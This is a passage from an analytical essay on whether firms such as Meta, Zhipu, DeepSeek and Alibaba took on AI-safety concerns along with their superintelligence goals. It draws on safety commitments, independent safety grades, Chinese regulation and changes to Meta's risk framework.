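The lack of a plan for controlling AGI does not show that these companies don't expect to build superintelligence. The institute found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind either, and hardly anyone doubts that those three are trying to build AGI. They have done much more research on controlling it, so the amount of such research is a better sign of a firm's expectations than whether it has a plan. But a firm that does little of this research may still believe in superintelligence and think, as Liang apparently does, that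 its dangers are not the main problem.

### Promises made in Seoul and in China

If the later firms inherited their goal from the safety community, they might also have inherited some of its worries. The inheritance argument can hold even if they didn't, since a company can copy OpenAI's ambition without its fears. But if the firms adopted the concern along with the goal, that would be good evidence of the community's influence, because copying a successful rival would not explain the concern.

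In May 2024 sixteen AI companies, including Zhipu, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework for assessing and managing severe risks from its models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in February 2025, when the next summit met in Paris. Zhipu had not published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the commitments.

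A Chinese industry alliance published its own safety commitments in December 2024, with DeepSeek among the seventeen initial signatories. The institute also lists DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba as signatories of a July 2025 version, which includes commitments to prepare for security incidents, disclose what the companies' models can and cannot do, and take part in international discussions of AI safety.

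| Firm | Earliest goal statement found | Safety commitments | Own risk framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | April 2023 | December 2024 (Chinese) | 3 December 2026, according to Yicai Global |
| Amazon | Mid-2023 | May 2024 (Seoul) | February 2025 |
| Meta | January 2024 | May 2024 (Seoul) | February 2025 |
| Zhipu | May 2024 | May 2024 (Seoul) | None found |
| Alibaba | February 2025 | By July 2025 (Chinese) | None found |
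| Microsoft | November 2025 | May 2024 (Seoul) | February 2025 |

DeepSeek, Amazon and Meta adopted the goal before they made their commitments, so the commitments cannot have caused it. Zhipu signed in the same month as Tang Jie's earliest dated statement about AGI, but the company had been building large models for about three years by then. A late signature is no evidence of why a firm's leaders chose the goal, though they may still have heard the arguments about AI risk earlier, as Zuckerberg did in 2014.

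Microsoft is the exception, because it signed the commitments eighteen months before it announced its Superintelligence Team. But signing is a poor explanation for what it did later, since the commitments do not include pursuing AGI, and Mistral, which rejected AGI as a goal, signed them too.

### The independent grades

The Future of Life Institute has the most detailed independent comparison. It collects evidence on 37 indicators, and a panel of seven outside experts uses it to grade the firms. The grades convert to scores from 0 to 4.3. The earlier scores below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The last column gives the July 2026 grade for existential safety, meaning preparation for the extreme risks of AI that could match or exceed people.

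| Firm | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | F |
| Zhipu | 1.12 | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

In July 2026 the three original laboratories with AI-risk founders averaged about 2.3, while Meta, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged about 0.9. These four firms evidently adopted the goal without most of the safety community's practices.

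The founders' beliefs do not fully explain the gap. Musk warned about AI for years before he started xAI, yet xAI scored lower than Meta, Zhipu and Alibaba. Rejecting AGI as a goal does not go with greater caution either. Mistral, which rejects it, came last, and the reviewers wrote that its leaders consistently play down the risks.

The institute is part of the safety community. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of its panel members share its concerns about advanced AI. The index therefore partly measures how closely a firm follows the practices this community recommends. This weakens it as a measure of how safe the companies are, but makes it useful for finding out whether firms that adopt the goal also adopt those practices.

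Some firms may have scored low more because they disclose little than because they neglect safety. The institute relies mostly on public documents and a survey that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so DeepSeek's grade does not reflect the risk policy that Yicai Global reported on in December. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release open models, because their customers add their own safety controls. The institute does not grade Microsoft or Amazon.

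### Who wanted the safety policies

Companies write safety policies to satisfy governments, to reassure customers, or because their leaders are worried about the risks. Only the last reason would suggest that a firm has adopted the safety community's concerns.

Chinese companies have acted on safety mostly because the government requires it. The institute's reviewers wrote that the ratings of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than "independent safety leadership". Chinese rules require companies to remove illegal content and label AI-generated content. Graylin agrees that the laboratories treat safety as compliance. His contacts close to the regulators understood "safety" to mean security and control of information, and he found that the laboratories paid little attention to the risk of losing control of AI. Several people told him that laboratories short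 of computing power are more likely to skimp on testing, so America would sell China more chips if it really cared about safety.

Paul Triolo, who went to the same conference, was more hopeful. He considered President Xi Jinping's remarks on AI safety groundbreaking, and he described a growing network of Chinese organisations that test advanced models and study catastrophic risk. His main examples were a state-supported laboratory in Shanghai, an institute at Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing. He and Graylin can both be right, since interest in these risks may be growing faster around the companies that chose AGI than inside them.

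Meta's record is more mixed. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its 2025 framework in April 2026, opens with the aim of bringing personal superintelligence to everyone. It also covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of control. Meta described it as "significantly updated and more rigorous", but the Future of Life Institute noted that the company had removed its firmest promises. Under the 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that reached the critical risk threshold and would not release one that reached the high threshold. It now promises to develop or deploy such models "with mitigations".

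Meta applied the new approach to its Muse Spark 1.1 model in July. Meta (2026) reported that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, posed a high risk in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and released the model.

Meta wrote much of this partly for legal reasons. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a risk framework, review it at least once a year, and report incidents, including some losses of control. Meta had resisted such obligations, lobbying against a stricter California bill in 2024 and declining to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta also had to consider its customers. In a remark the institute quotes, Wang said that people will not trust Meta with an AI that knows them intimately unless the company behaves responsibly.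 Microsoft's promise of a "humanist" superintelligence appeals to banks and hospitals for a similar reason.

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, is the best example of a leader acting without such pressure. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. When the institute checked, fifteen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had.

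Zhang's signature is hard to explain as compliance or marketing. But it put him at little disadvantage, because a ban would bind his competitors too. Zhipu has still not published the framework it promised in Seoul, and in mid-2026 Tang Jie told its staff to put AGI ahead of short-term sales. Zhang may well be worried about superintelligence, but he signed six years after Zhipu began.

A leader's concern about AI risk does not guarantee strict policies. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause if their models become too dangerous. Anthropic once promised to pause regardless of what others did, but now makes any delay depend partly on having a significant lead over its competitors. Competition has therefore loosened safeguards even at a company whose founders were concerned about AI risk when they left OpenAI. Weak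 policies at Alibaba or Meta do not prove that nobody there is concerned.

### When a label becomes a goal

Even if the label explanation is right and Zuckerberg said "superintelligence" only to attract researchers, the goal could still come to direct Meta's research. Some of the people he hired believed in it, and they now choose the experiments, decide what counts as progress and might leave if Meta gave the goal up.

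There is some evidence that the newcomers brought their beliefs with them to Meta. The Future of Life Institute found that the company spoke more about catastrophic risk after its leadership changed in 2025. Meta's superintelligence unit has a team for preparedness and alignment, which helped write the July safety report. In 2026 Wang said it was important to "take superintelligence seriously" and to rebuild one's other assumptions around it. The institute's source for these remarks is an article on the site OfficeChai. According to the article's headline, Wang believes Meta initially lacked conviction that superintelligence was coming.

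If that is accurate, Meta declared its goal first and came to believe in it later. But Wang is not a neutral witness, because the comparison flatters the leaders who arrived with him. By 2026, California's law had also come into force, Yann LeCun had left, and AI models had become much more capable. Any of these changes could have made Meta's managers talk more about risk.

Microsoft and Amazon also hired believers in the goal, but with less effect. Mustafa Suleyman stopped running Microsoft's Superintelligence Team within a year of starting it, and David Luan left Amazon after less than two years. Both men worked for chief executives who had other priorities and could reorganise the work around them. Wang works for a founder who controls a majority of Meta's votes and has staked his reputation on superintelligence, so Meta's recruits have had more time and money to build a research programme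 for it.
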